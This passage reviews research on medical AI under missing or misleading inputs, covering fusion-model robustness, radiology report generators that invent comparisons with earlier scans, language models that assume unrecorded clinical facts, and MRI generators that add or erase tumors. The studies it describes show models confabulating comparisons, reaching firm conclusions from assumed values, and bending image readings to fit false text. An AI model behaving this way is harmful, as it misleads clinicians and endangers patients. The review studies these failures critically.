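Losing half of the channels reduced every model's performance more than losing half of the recorded time. This makes sense for hourly measurements, since a patient's temperature at three o'clock helps predict the temperature at four, while the rest of the record may not reveal the lactate level. Heart tracings can behave differently because their twelve leads all record the same heartbeat from different positions. On one collection of tracings, CLIMB's score fell by 0.014 when half of the leads were missing and by 0.045 when half of the recorded time was missing.

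A model whose score drops little when inputs are missing can still perform poorly. ShaSpec lost the least when half of the channels were missing, but it had the lowest score in every column. FuseMoE lost nearly twice as much and was still the most accurate.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the type of design is the best predictor of a model's robustness, and that CLIMB and MIRA, which encode each channel separately, are the most robust to lost channels. Their averages don't support the claim about CLIMB and MIRA. With half of the channels missing, ShaSpec lost less performance than CLIMB and MIRA did on average on eight of the nine datasets, although on one of those eight ShaSpec had failed to learn the task even from complete data. They also argue that being large doesn't make a model robust, citing FuseMoE as a large model that performed badly when channels were missing, but the paper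 gives FuseMoE's size as 256 million parameters in one place and 5 million in another.

The benchmark is also easier than it appears. It trained every model except Maestro with the same share of data missing as in the test, whereas a hospital would more often train a model on fairly complete records and then lose a data feed without warning. The benchmark also drops each channel independently, but real channels can fail together. At a 50% drop rate, the chance of losing all 30 vital signs and laboratory values at once is about one in a billion, yet a single broken connection can cause that loss. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this second limitation and leave the loss of whole sources to future work.

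Maestro is the only one of the six models trained with modality dropout, in which the chance of dropping a channel rises to a ceiling of 40%. On data from wearable sensors with half of the channels missing, its AUROC fell from 0.956 to 0.864, the largest fall of any model. Zheng and colleagues infer that the training protects a model only up to the highest dropout rate used in training, and advise developers to set the ceiling at the worst loss they expect. The advice is sensible, but the experiment doesn't establish that the ceiling caused the large fall. Maestro was not trained with a higher ceiling for comparison, and even with 20% of channels missing, well under the ceiling, its AUROC fell more on this dataset than that of four of the other five models.

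#### Filling in the signal

Zheng and colleagues also tried to repair the heart tracings before classifying them, using a diffusion model, which generates data by starting from noise and removing it in steps. The repair helped when stretches of time were missing. With half of each lead gone, it raised Flex-MoE's score from 0.706 to 0.744, compared with 0.772 on complete data. When whole leads were missing, the repair made all three models tested perform worse, and Flex-MoE's score fell from 0.707 to 0.678.

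The diffusion model had learned to fill short gaps using the rest of the same lead. When an entire lead was absent, the model had no signal from that lead to use, so it produced a plausible lead unrelated to the patient. A method that used the other eleven leads might do better, but this experiment didn't test one.

### Removing the X-ray or the clinical data

The study by Caruso and colleagues is closer to the case of the man in the emergency department. They used one chest X-ray from each of 62,071 patients, paired with age, sex, ethnicity, six vital signs and a short description of the complaint, but no laboratory results. The model estimates a probability for each of 14 labels, including pneumothorax and "no finding".

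They ran two stress tests. In the first, they removed one modality from up to 75% of the training patients and tested the model on complete data. In the second, they trained the model on complete data using the dropout procedure above, then removed one modality from up to 100% of the test patients. The table gives the average AUROC across the labels.

| Patients without the modality | Training: no clinical data | Training: no X-ray | Test: no clinical data | Test: no X-ray |
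|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.826 | 0.826 | 0.826 | 0.826 |
| 25% | 0.829 | 0.816 | 0.811 | 0.771 |
| 50% | 0.826 | 0.818 | 0.803 | 0.738 |
| 75% | 0.822 | 0.806 | 0.799 | 0.719 |
| 100% | – | – | 0.801 | 0.718 |

Gaps in the training data barely affected performance, which is encouraging for hospitals with incomplete archives. When the model was in use, performance fell only slightly without the clinical data but a lot without the X-ray. Without clinical data, the model still beat one trained on X-rays alone (0.784), so training on both modalities had improved how it interpreted the image. Without X-rays, it did no better than a model trained on clinical data alone (0.723).

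Caruso and colleagues credit the mask for this resilience and describe their method as the best across all conditions. But when X-rays were missing, switching to the clinical-data model did as well or very slightly better at every level. When clinical data were missing, a cruder method that keeps the largest value in each position of the available encodings did better, although its score fell to 0.646 without X-rays.

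The mask clearly worked better than filling gaps with zeros. A version of the same model that used zeros fell to an AUROC of 0.558 when all the clinical data were missing, barely better than guessing. If that version was trained without dropout, it was first given zeros for missing data in the test, which would explain why it did so much worse than the model with zero placeholders that Gu and colleagues tested.

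#### What the averages hide

The figures decline gradually only because they are averages over all patients, each of whom either has an X-ray or doesn't. When 25% of X-rays are missing, three-quarters of the patients get a prediction as good as before, and the others get one like those in the bottom row.

The averages also suggest a problem that the paper doesn't discuss, which is that AUROC is lower when only one patient in a pair has an X-ray than when neither does. AUROC compares pairs of patients. When half of the patients lack an X-ray, about half of the pairs are matched (both patients have an X-ray, or neither does) and half are mixed. The matched pairs should average (0.826 + 0.718) / 2 = 0.772. Since the overall figure is 0.738, the mixed pairs must average about 0.70, compared with 0.718 for patients who all lack an X-ray.

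This suggests that scores for patients with and without an X-ray are not on the same scale. If so, a hospital that ranked all patients by score would put some in the wrong order just because an image was missing.

The average gives more weight to labels with more positive cases, so "no finding" accounts for over a third of it and pneumothorax (collapsed lung) for about 1%. A model could lose nearly all of its ability to detect a pneumothorax without changing the average much.

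### When the gap itself becomes a predictor

Zheng, Caruso and their colleagues removed data at random. *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* keeps the gaps already present in hospital records and uses them for prediction. Its main dataset covers 20,000 MIMIC-IV patients and four modalities: structured records, X-rays, discharge summaries and radiology reports. Among patients with all four, 20.7% returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 13.3% of the others. For admission to intensive care within 90 days, the figures were 7.1% and 3.2%.

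The model uses this difference for prediction in two places. First, it records which inputs each patient has as a row of ones and zeros, such as 1, 0, 1, 1 for a patient without an X-ray. A small network converts the row into gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that scale the numbers in each available input's encoding. The same radiology report can therefore affect the prediction more or less depending on what else is in the record.

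Second, it corrects the finished predictions pattern by pattern. For each pattern δ, it takes patients held back from training and computes

τ(δ) = average of (y − p)

where y is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't, and p is the predicted probability. Suppose the model gives held-back patients with all four modalities an average readmission risk of 18%, and 21% of them return. It then adds 3 percentage points to the risk of every later patient with that pattern. It skips corrections below a threshold and makes none for patterns it has never seen.

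Compared with the best of 13 other methods, the model raised the AUROC for readmission from 0.741 to 0.773 and for intensive-care admission from 0.845 to 0.868. On eICU, a database covering 208 US hospitals, it raised the readmission AUROC from 0.801 to 0.819. An earlier version of the paper reported an AUROC of 0.982 for intensive-care admission in MIMIC-IV. The revision also changed which records count as available, so 35% of patients now lack a discharge summary, up from 24.5%. Such large changes between versions are a reason to be cautious about the size of the benefit.

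The method depends on doctors continuing to order tests as they did when the data were collected. If the hospital started to X-ray every patient on admission, many ordinary patients would have all four modalities, and the model would add 3 points to their risk although nothing about them had changed. A broken link to the radiology system would cause the opposite error. According to the paper, performance can suffer when gaps are random or have nonclinical causes.

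Doctors' test-ordering habits also differ between hospitals. *Toward universal representations of the living* (2026) points out that an absent test may reflect a hospital's resources or local practice, so the same pattern of missing tests can mean different things in two hospitals that treat identical patients. To test for this problem, researchers would need to train a model where doctors order tests one way and evaluate it where they order them another way. The eICU results don't settle the question, because the training and test patients came from the same database.

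The paper also describes its correction as a treatment effect, because ordering a test can change a patient's care. The average error for a pattern can't separate that effect from doctors' tendency to test sicker patients more. This hardly matters for prediction, but it means the correction isn't a reliable estimate of what ordering another scan would do.

### What the scores leave out

These studies mainly measure how well a model ranks or classifies patients when data are missing. The table shows what else they evaluated.

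| Study | Calibration | Warning about the gap | Option to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Caruso and colleagues | No | No | No; uncertainty estimates left to future work |
| Gu and colleagues | No | No | A related score, but no rule for declining |
| *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* | Yes, in part | No | No |

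The lack of calibration results matters because a model can still rank patients well when its probabilities are wrong. If a lost input halved every patient's estimated risk, the AUROC would not change, but a hospital that alerts a doctor when the estimated risk reaches 10% would miss many patients. A result in MuteBench hints at this problem. When Flex-MoE lost half of its channels on the wearable-sensor data, its AUROC fell by 0.054, while its F1 score, which depends on the final decisions instead of the ranking, fell by 0.152.

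The study of non-random gaps does adjust its probabilities, and it reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. But the Brier score depends on both calibration and how well the model separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't. It therefore can't show by itself whether about 10% of the patients without an X-ray who are given a 10% risk have the outcome.

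Gu and colleagues report the area under a risk-coverage curve, which is normally a model's average error rate as it answers more and more cases, starting with those it is surest about. This is close to a test of abstention. For embolism, the area was 0.397 with both modalities and 0.422 with the scan alone (lower is better). For lung cancer, the values were above 0.93. A model that always predicted "no cancer" would be wrong in at most about one case in eight, so these can't be ordinary error rates, and it is hard to draw conclusions about abstention from them.

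The design by Hou and colleagues goes furthest, because it would send uncertain cases to a slower second stage that generates the missing data. This stage is another model rather than a doctor, and they were still evaluating it when they published.

#### A smooth decline can hide the loss

A model that copes well with missing data may be harder to supervise than one that crashes, because staff would notice a crash and repair the data feed the same morning. If the feed of clinical data to Caruso and colleagues' model failed for a week, its AUROC would drop from about 0.83 to 0.80. Doctors could not notice this drop from the model's scores, and confirming it would take a large number of patients with known diagnoses.

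Inspecting the model may not reveal the loss either. *The Application of Multimodal Data Fusion Algorithm MULTINet in Postoperative Risk Assessment* (2025) studied patients after a heart-valve procedure and found that when a modality was absent, the model gave more attention to a set of learned features. The paper takes this as a sign that the model compensated for the missing data. The attention weights show that the model relied more on those features, but not that the features accurately described the patient.

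Predictions from incomplete data can still be useful. A doctor whose scanner is down has to decide anyway, and a ranking with an AUROC of 0.72 is much better than no ranking. A rule that accepts only complete data could also reject the better prediction. On MIMIC-IV, FuseMoE with half of its channels missing was more accurate than ShaSpec with none missing.

That is a reason to give the estimate, but it doesn't justify leaving out which inputs were missing. A masked model needs a list of the inputs that arrived in order to run, so its developers could show that list beside the score without reducing accuracy. None of these studies showed its scores to doctors, so it is still unknown whether doctors make better decisions when the model gives an estimate labelled with its missing inputs or when it refuses to give one.

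The list's accuracy also depends on how the data were prepared. Zheng and colleagues filled gaps within a stay in the MIMIC-IV data by carrying old measurements forward, so a blood pressure from six hours earlier counts as present.

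## Experiments with missing or misleading notes, lab results and earlier scans

Unlike a fusion model, a language model has no fixed place for each input. If nobody includes the man's blood results or his last X-ray report, the model receives a shorter text, and it can write about the missing material as fluently as about the rest.

### Comparisons with scans the model never saw

Radiologists usually compare an X-ray with the patient's earlier ones, and their reports include these comparisons, such as that the heart size is "stable" or that a shadow has grown. Models that draft reports have learned to use this wording, and they use it even when they receive only one image. A draft for the man with chest pain could state "no interval change" even though the model never received an earlier X-ray.

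In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) traced these false references to priors, or earlier examinations, back to the training data. They searched MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports, for 18 words such as "unchanged", "stable" and "previous", and found at least one in 76% of the reports. The figure is somewhat too high, because "change" can also describe a current finding, as in "degenerative changes in the spine".

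The habit forms in a few steps:

1. A radiologist compares a new X-ray with an old one and writes "heart size is unchanged".
2. The training set pairs that sentence with the new X-ray alone.
3. Training rewards the model for predicting the radiologist's words from that one image.
4. Comparisons are so common that writing "unchanged" often earns the reward, although no single image can show it.

The model has learned to predict what a radiologist would have written, including sentences based on information that the radiologist had and the model lacks. When the model puts such a sentence in its draft, the sentence is a confabulation, even though it was true in the original report.

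A false "stable" can delay treatment and a false "worsening" can lead to unnecessary procedures, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*. Even a harmless-looking comparison can displace information, since "cardiac size is unchanged" leaves out whether the heart is enlarged. False comparisons are also easy to miss, because many hospital patients do have earlier X-rays and a comparison looks normal. A doctor would have to open the old image to find the error.

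#### Attempts to remove the habit

One remedy is to remove references to earlier studies from the training reports. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small language model to delete the words that make these references, which cut the number of such words in the collection by 68%. A report-writing model retrained on the cleaned text then scored slightly better against reports from which medical experts had removed the comparisons. Any model that stops making comparisons will look more like reports without them, which explains part of the gain.

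In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), 43% of the generated reports referred to earlier studies that the model had not received. Deleting every sentence with such a reference from the training reports and retraining the model reduced these hallucinations by 99.8%, while the score for identifying diseases fell by 4%.

Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, tried to correct a model that had already learned the habit. They had GPT-4 edit 19,806 reports to remove comparisons, then trained the model to prefer each edited report to its original. Direct preference optimization does this by reducing the loss

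loss = −log σ(β × [g(edited) − g(original)])

where g(report) is the logarithm of how much likelier the model has become to write that report than it was before this training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model moves toward the edited version and away from the original. Most lines are identical in both versions, so the researchers also tried giving those lines half weight or none.

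| Training | Reports that mention an earlier exam | Such lines per report | Reports with a major error (33 cases read by experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 52% | 1.34 | 64% |
| Ordinary training on the edited reports | 56% | 1.28 | 61% |
| Preference training, all lines equal | 27% | 0.42 | 64% |
| Preference training, identical lines at half weight | 21% | 0.28 | 85% |
| Preference training, identical lines ignored | 25% | 0.39 | 70% |

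The version with the fewest invented comparisons also had the most major errors, but the difference was 28 reports against 21 in a test of only 33 cases. All five versions made major errors in most reports, so none was close to usable.

The model in the second row probably kept making comparisons because its training reports still contained them. Banerjee and colleagues' counts show that GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references, leaving 23,169 lines with a comparison in 19,806 edited reports, or 1.17 per report. A model that imitated those reports faithfully would produce about as many, and the trained model produced 1.28. Banerjee and colleagues conclude from this result that better data alone can't remove the habit, but the 99.8% reduction in the 2023 experiment suggests that more thoroughly cleaned data can work.

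Li and colleagues object to cleaning for another reason. A model that has never read a comparison cannot write a true one when the hospital does supply an earlier scan. They leave the model as it is and adjust it while it writes. From pairs of reports with and without comparisons, they calculate a direction v in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to comparison language, after separating it from the directions that carry medical findings. At each step they replace the internal state h with

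h′ = h + λv

where λ sets how strongly the adjustment pushes the wording away from comparisons. On MIMIC-CXR, the estimated probability of an invented comparison fell from 0.24 to 0.19, and the score for identifying diseases rose from 0.22 to 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That is a much smaller reduction than retraining achieved, although the studies measured it differently.

The advantage of this method is that a hospital can switch it off for patients whose earlier scans are available. But the software then needs information on whether an earlier scan arrived, which it could also include in the report.

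Another approach is to give the model the missing context. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) builds a training set that includes the patient's history and additional views of the chest, partly to keep the model from referring to studies that don't exist. This should help when the history is available, but it makes the model more dependent on that history, so developers would also need to test what it writes when the link to the archive fails.

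More recent report-writing models vary widely in how often they hallucinate. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* examined more than 1,400 emergency-department reports from each of several systems. It found hallucinations in 17.4% of reports from MAIRA-2, 12.3% from MedVersa, 11.0% from Lingshu, 5.4% from MedGemma and 0.3% from AIRead, compared with 0.1% from radiologists. These rates cover hallucinations of every kind. If the reviewers counted invented comparisons as hallucinations, these models invent comparisons much less often than the earlier ones did (43% and 52%), but confirming that would require a separate count.

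### Withheld history and laboratory results

Evidence about missing histories and laboratory results is more limited than that about missing images. The experiments are smaller, many use invented patients, and there seems to be no published count of how often a language model reports a specific laboratory value it never received.

*MedClarify* (2026) found that hiding part of a case generally made Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, less accurate at diagnosis. The study used written cases from three collections and hid one kind of information at a time, such as symptoms, past illnesses or laboratory tests. The model had to answer immediately, so the test couldn't show whether it would have asked for the missing information.

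Models often don't recognize that a case is incomplete. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers cut patients' histories to 20% of their original content. The share of cases in which a model recognized that it could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and the models did not consider more diagnoses. With complete histories, the same class of model identified the correct diagnosis 97.5% of the time.

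#### Assuming the missing value

A missing fact doesn't always matter, so a model that refused to answer whenever something was missing would sometimes refuse needlessly. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when a missing fact matters, using 16 clinical scoring systems in which a doctor adds up points and acts if the total reaches a threshold.

One of these is the CHADS₂ score, which estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or a brief stroke-like attack. A total of 2 or more means high risk. Suppose a 68-year-old woman has high blood pressure but no heart failure or earlier stroke, and her record doesn't mention diabetes. Her total is 1 or 2, so nobody can tell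 whether her risk is high. If she also had heart failure, her total would be at least 2, and she would be at high risk with or without diabetes.

Let S_min and S_max be the lowest and highest totals that the known facts allow, and let T be the threshold. The patient meets the criterion if S_min ≥ T and doesn't if S_max < T. Otherwise the correct answer is "unable to determine".

The researchers wrote 94 cases and gave them to eight models, testing each model only on the scores it could explain correctly. With complete information, the models were right at least 93% of the time. The table shows how often they were right when facts were missing. In the cautious prompt, the researchers told the model to reason step by step and to choose "unable to determine" when uncertain.

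| Model | Enough known to decide: plain prompt | Enough known: cautious prompt | Too little known: plain prompt | Too little known: cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 85% | 11% | 57% |
| o3-pro | 97% | 97% | 34% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 86% | 57% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 43% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 93% | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 62% | 64% | 86% |
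| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% | 89% | 32% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 72% | 62% | 69% |

Under the plain prompt, GPT-5.2 gave a definite answer in nearly nine out of ten cases that had too little information. A physician classified the 125 errors that the models made when told to reason step by step without the extra caution. In 102 of them, the model assumed a plausible value for the missing fact and then reached a firm conclusion.

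In Watanabe and colleagues' experiments, the cautious prompt made Llama 4 Maverick refuse too often, but it improved GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on the cases with too little information without making them worse on the others. These results don't support the paper's claim that reducing premature answers inevitably increases unnecessary refusals. Each percentage is based on only about 20 to 30 cases, so small differences mean little.

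The models' assumption that an unmentioned condition is absent has some basis. Doctors often leave out conditions that a patient doesn't have, so a note that lists high blood pressure but not diabetes usually describes someone without diabetes. But a doctor who sees only the model's answer, "low stroke risk", has no reason to check for diabetes. Asking models to review their own answers did not help them identify the cases with too little information.

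#### Reading "not measured" as good news

A hospital can also tell the model explicitly which tests are missing. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2025) studied models that estimate a patient's risk of dying in a cardiac care unit from a written list of measurements. One format includes tests that nobody performed, with entries such as "Lactate: Not measured".

The paper quotes an answer from a model that had been given an instruction meant to steer how it handles missing data. The model wrote that the missing measurements of oxygen saturation and two kinds of white blood cell "may reflect clinical stability or lack of active infection", and counted their absence as protective.

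The inference fails if staff took the samples but the results never reached the program. A fusion model that has learned from patterns of missing tests has the same weakness. Unlike a fusion model's score, the written answer lets a doctor see the inference and reject it. But this single example doesn't show how often models reason this way.

#### Asking for more

A good clinician with too little information would often ask a question, but language models have not been good at this. Yang and Wu (2026) note in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* that telling models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse in MediQ, a 2024 benchmark.

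Yang and Wu tested newer models on 50 synthetic patients, showing 25%, 50%, 75% and all of each patient's history, for 200 situations in total. The models could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. Yang and Wu didn't tell them how much of the history was hidden, and instructed them never to assume a finding they hadn't observed.

Given identical evidence, at least two of the three models disagreed in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more information 80% of the time when it had a quarter of the history, and 50% of the time when it had the whole history and there was nothing left to ask for. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three-quarters of the history. GPT-5.6 Terra passed cases to a clinician more often than Gemini did, but it ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the comparison may not be fair to it.

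The study also tested whether Qwen's questions helped it diagnose. In 105 situations, it compared giving Qwen the answer to its own question with giving it the answer to a randomly chosen one. Qwen gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after its own question and 57% after a random one, but those diagnoses were no more accurate (65% and 67% correct, respectively). The answers to its own questions may have made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis without making it more accurate, although even the difference in how often it gave one could be due to chance.

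Yang and Wu then took away the option to ask, so that Qwen could only diagnose or abstain.

| Outcome in 200 situations | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

When Qwen could ask questions, it made 27 fewer correct diagnoses and two fewer wrong ones overall. With the full history, it made seven fewer wrong diagnoses, probably because it so often asked for facts that didn't exist and therefore never answered. That leaves five more wrong diagnoses in the 150 situations where information really was missing. Five extra errors could easily be chance, but there is no sign that asking made Qwen safer in the situations where it should have helped most.

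These results contrast with the experiment in which models hardly ever recognized that a history was incomplete. One likely reason is that Yang and Wu listed asking among the permitted answers. A model that asks when offered the choice may still make assumptions when a doctor types in a short history and requests a diagnosis.

### A missing note and a wrong note

Clinical notes also affect how models read images. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* tested seven models on radiology images with and without clinical context. Adding the context raised accuracy substantially, correcting many diagnoses but turning some correct ones into errors.

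*Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of a model's success comes from the text. It used 945 picture puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with five possible answers. GPT-4V Turbo, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, got 63% right with both the image and the text, 48% with the text alone and 37% with the image alone. When the text was little more than "What is the diagnosis?", the model often refused to answer without the image.

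The model had solved 348 of the puzzles from the image alone. Adding a wrong diagnosis from a fictional colleague to these puzzles cut its accuracy from 100% to 27%. Adding instead a made-up patient history that pointed to the wrong disease cut it to 7%. The model often reinterpreted the image to fit the text and rarely detected the conflict between them.

The starting figure of 100% overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers chose puzzles it had already solved, some of them by luck. If it had recognized some images and guessed among five options on the rest, about two in five of its 348 correct answers would have been lucky guesses. Its accuracy on a second attempt without false text would then have been about 66%. The fall to 27% or 7% is far too large for luck to explain.

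A stronger objection is that a patient's history is real evidence, so a doctor who reads a classic history of one disease and sees an image of another should hesitate too. The human scores in the study come from people who answered the original puzzles, so they don't show how much the same false text would mislead doctors. Buckley and colleagues mention a patient whose doctors repeatedly overlooked a spinal abnormality on an MRI because of the written interpretation. But a doctor could point out that the history and the image don't match, which the model rarely did.

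GPT-4V Turbo is long out of date, and Felizzi and colleagues found, using invented specialists, that newer models differ in how easily text sways them. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports a stress test with two questions about back pain. In both, the history suggested the main diagnosis, but the image was needed for a second one. No model earned full marks. The paper concludes that the models failed to detect what the image showed, but with only two questions, they may also have detected it and left it out of their answers.

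A wrong note is harder to notice than a missing one. If the man's triage note fails to arrive, a simple check for an empty field can catch the problem, and a model given only an image and a question has less information from which to build an explanation. If the program receives the note of the man in the next bay, every field is full and the text reads normally. Only a conflict with the other data, such as a history of a twisted ankle beside an X-ray of a collapsed lung, could reveal the error. If the two patients have similar complaints, there may be no such conflict.

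A note that omits a fact falls between a missing input and a corrupted one. A check for an empty field passes because the note is present, so the model has to detect, for example, that the note doesn't mention diabetes.

If a model invents a comparison with an earlier scan in a draft report and a doctor signs it, the error enters the patient's record. If the report calls a new shadow on the lung "unchanged", the next model to read the record gets text that contradicts the image. In the puzzles, the model usually followed text of this kind over an image that it had read correctly without the text.

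## Studies of brain MRI software that works around or generates a missing scan

An MRI examination for a brain tumor produces several kinds of image, called sequences, and software that outlines tumors usually takes four of them as input. *Multi-modal brain MRI synthesis based on SwinUNETR* (Pang, Guo and Ye, 2025) describes what each one shows. A T1 scan shows the anatomy in fine detail, along with any bleeding or fat in the tumor. A T2 scan is sensitive to water, so swelling stands out. FLAIR suppresses the signal from the fluid in and around the brain, which makes nearby lesions easier to see. The fourth is a T1 scan taken after an injection of a gadolinium-based contrast agent. The agent leaks out where a tumor has damaged the barrier between the blood and the brain, and those areas appear bright, or "enhance".

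Any of the four scans can be missing. *GliomaINK* (Bhattacharya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) attributes missing scans to patient movement, lack of time, emergencies, metal artifacts, differences in scanning protocols and allergies to the contrast agent. Doctors may also avoid gadolinium contrast in patients with kidney disease and in children who need many scans. For these patients the contrast scan is omitted on purpose, so the hospital can't simply acquire it later.

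Some developers train segmentation models, which outline the tumor, to work with whichever MRI sequences are available. Others generate the missing scan from the scans they have. Generating a scan goes further than estimating an encoding inside a fusion model, because it produces an image that a doctor can read.

### Outlining a tumor with fewer scans

Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *Tackling Dual-stage Missing Modalities in Brain Tumor Segmentation via Robust Modality Reconstruction*, presented a segmentation model at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. To imitate incomplete hospital archives, they deleted one to three sequences from nearly all of their 199 training patients, leaving only about two with all four. The training works as follows:

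1. Hide sequences and parts of images, and train a model to reconstruct them.
2. Use the reconstructions to complete each training patient's examination, and give the completed set to a "teacher" model.
3. Give a "student" model fewer sequences, and train it to match both the teacher's internal features and the expert's outline.
4. In use, run only the student, which adjusts some of its parameters according to the images and a short text listing the sequences it received.

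The usual measure of accuracy is the Dice score, which compares the model's region A with the expert's region B:

Dice = 2 × (volume shared by A and B) / (volume of A + volume of B)

The table gives the model's scores on 57 test patients. The scale runs from 0% for regions that don't overlap to 100% for a perfect match. The whole tumor includes the surrounding swelling, which the tumor core excludes.

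| Scans supplied | Enhancing tumor | Tumor core | Whole tumor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 74.6% | 82.9% | 88.9% |
| All but T1 | 74.1% | 83.5% | 88.6% |
| All but T2 | 73.9% | 83.6% | 88.4% |
| All but FLAIR | 75.2% | 83.1% | 86.3% |
| All but contrast T1 | 44.0% | 73.2% | 89.4% |
| Contrast T1 only | 75.0% | 83.3% | 75.6% |

Losing T1, T2 or FLAIR has little effect if the other three scans are present. Losing the contrast scan lowers the score for the enhancing tumor by 30 points but doesn't lower the score for the whole tumor, so a doctor could see an accurate outer boundary with an unreliable enhancing region drawn inside it.

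The paper's summary score for the enhancing tumor is 60.2%, averaged over all 15 possible combinations of scans. The eight combinations with the contrast scan scored between 73% and 76%, and the seven without it scored between 39% and 49%, so a hospital needs the score for the scans it has.

### How a generated scan can add or remove disease

*Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) showed early on what can go wrong when software generates the missing scan instead. The study used CycleGAN, a method that trains networks against each other. A generator turns a FLAIR scan into an image that looks like a T1 scan, and a discriminator learns to tell generated images from real T1 scans. Training pushes the generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

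The real T1 scans don't have to come from the same patients as the FLAIR scans. If none of the real T1 scans contains a tumor, a tumor identifies a generated image as fake, so training favors leaving it out. If all of them contain tumors, training favors adding one. CycleGAN partly guards against this by translating each generated image back into a FLAIR scan and penalizing any difference from the original. But the generator can encode the information needed for this reverse translation in the image without showing a recognizable tumor.

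Cohen and colleagues tested this on simulated brain scans. Half of the FLAIR images used to train CycleGAN had tumors, while the share of T1 images with tumors ranged from 0% to 100% in 11 steps. They also trained two kinds of network on matched pairs of images, one with a discriminator that saw both images in a pair and one that only minimized the difference between pixels. They tested the resulting 33 models on the same 300 images and used a separate classifier to check each generated scan for a tumor.

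The share of CycleGAN's test outputs that appeared to have a tumor rose with the share of tumor images in its T1 training set, although the test patients were the same each time. The paired model with a discriminator gave steadier results, but its pixel errors still varied with that share. The pixel-difference network was the most consistent and failed mainly when its training set contained no tumors.

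Cohen and colleagues call their example a caricature, and the classifier was right only 80% of the time. No company would deliberately train a tumor product on healthy brains, but an ordinary training set may contain almost no cases of a rare disease. The same mechanism could then remove signs of that disease from the generated scan.

Balanced training data wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the available scans may not determine what the missing one would show. Suppose 100 patients have the same small abnormality on their T1, T2 and FLAIR scans, and contrast would make it light up in 20 of them. Even a perfectly trained generator has no good option:

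- If training minimizes the absolute difference between pixels, the best image for every patient shows no enhancement, which erases 20 real findings.
- If training minimizes the squared difference, the best image for every patient shows a spot at a fifth of its full brightness.
- If the generator reproduces the true frequencies, it shows a bright spot in about 20 patients but can't know which. On average it gets 4 of the 20 real spots right, misses 16 and invents 16.

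As with other imputation, the correct answer is a 20% chance of enhancement, which a single realistic picture can't express.

### Tests of recent generators

Gkotsis, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Downstream evaluation of synthetic AI-generated T1-weighted contrast-enhanced MR images in glioma segmentation*, found both kinds of error. The researchers work for GE HealthCare, which sells MRI scanners and contrast agents. They used data from 335 patients with gliomas, a common type of brain tumor, to train three generators to produce the contrast scan from the other three scans.

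On slices through the tumor, the generated scans scored between 0.949 and 0.957 for structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows across two images and equals 1 when they are identical. Yet one of the three generators drew a bright ring, a typical sign of an aggressive tumor, around a low-grade glioma. In another patient, all three generators almost entirely missed a small lesion at the back of the brain. In a third patient, who had already had surgery, all three left out a small enhancing area that suggested the tumor was returning. Medical physicists picked out these examples by eye, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors happen.

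The errors were largest within the enhancing tumor, where the contrast agent matters most. The best generator's average error was 18% there, compared with 7% on slices through the tumor. Gkotsis and colleagues also trained a segmentation model on each set of scans and measured its Dice scores.

| Scans supplied | Enhancing tumor | Tumor core | Whole tumor |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, T2 and FLAIR only | 43.4% | 65.6% | 87.5% |
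| Plus contrast scan from generator 1 (neural field) | 67.5% | 67.1% | 87.1% |
| Plus contrast scan from generator 2 (diffusion model) | 48.7% | 70.7% | 87.4% |
| Plus contrast scan from generator 3 (both combined) | 73.9% | 73.2% | 87.6% |
| Plus real contrast scan | 74.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% |

The third generator's gain on the enhancing tumor is surprising, because a generated scan can't contain any information about the patient that wasn't in the original three. Training on other patients' real contrast scans probably helped the generator extract information that the plain segmentation model missed. The experiment trained and tested each segmentation model on the same kind of scans, so it doesn't show how a model trained on real scans would respond to a generated one.

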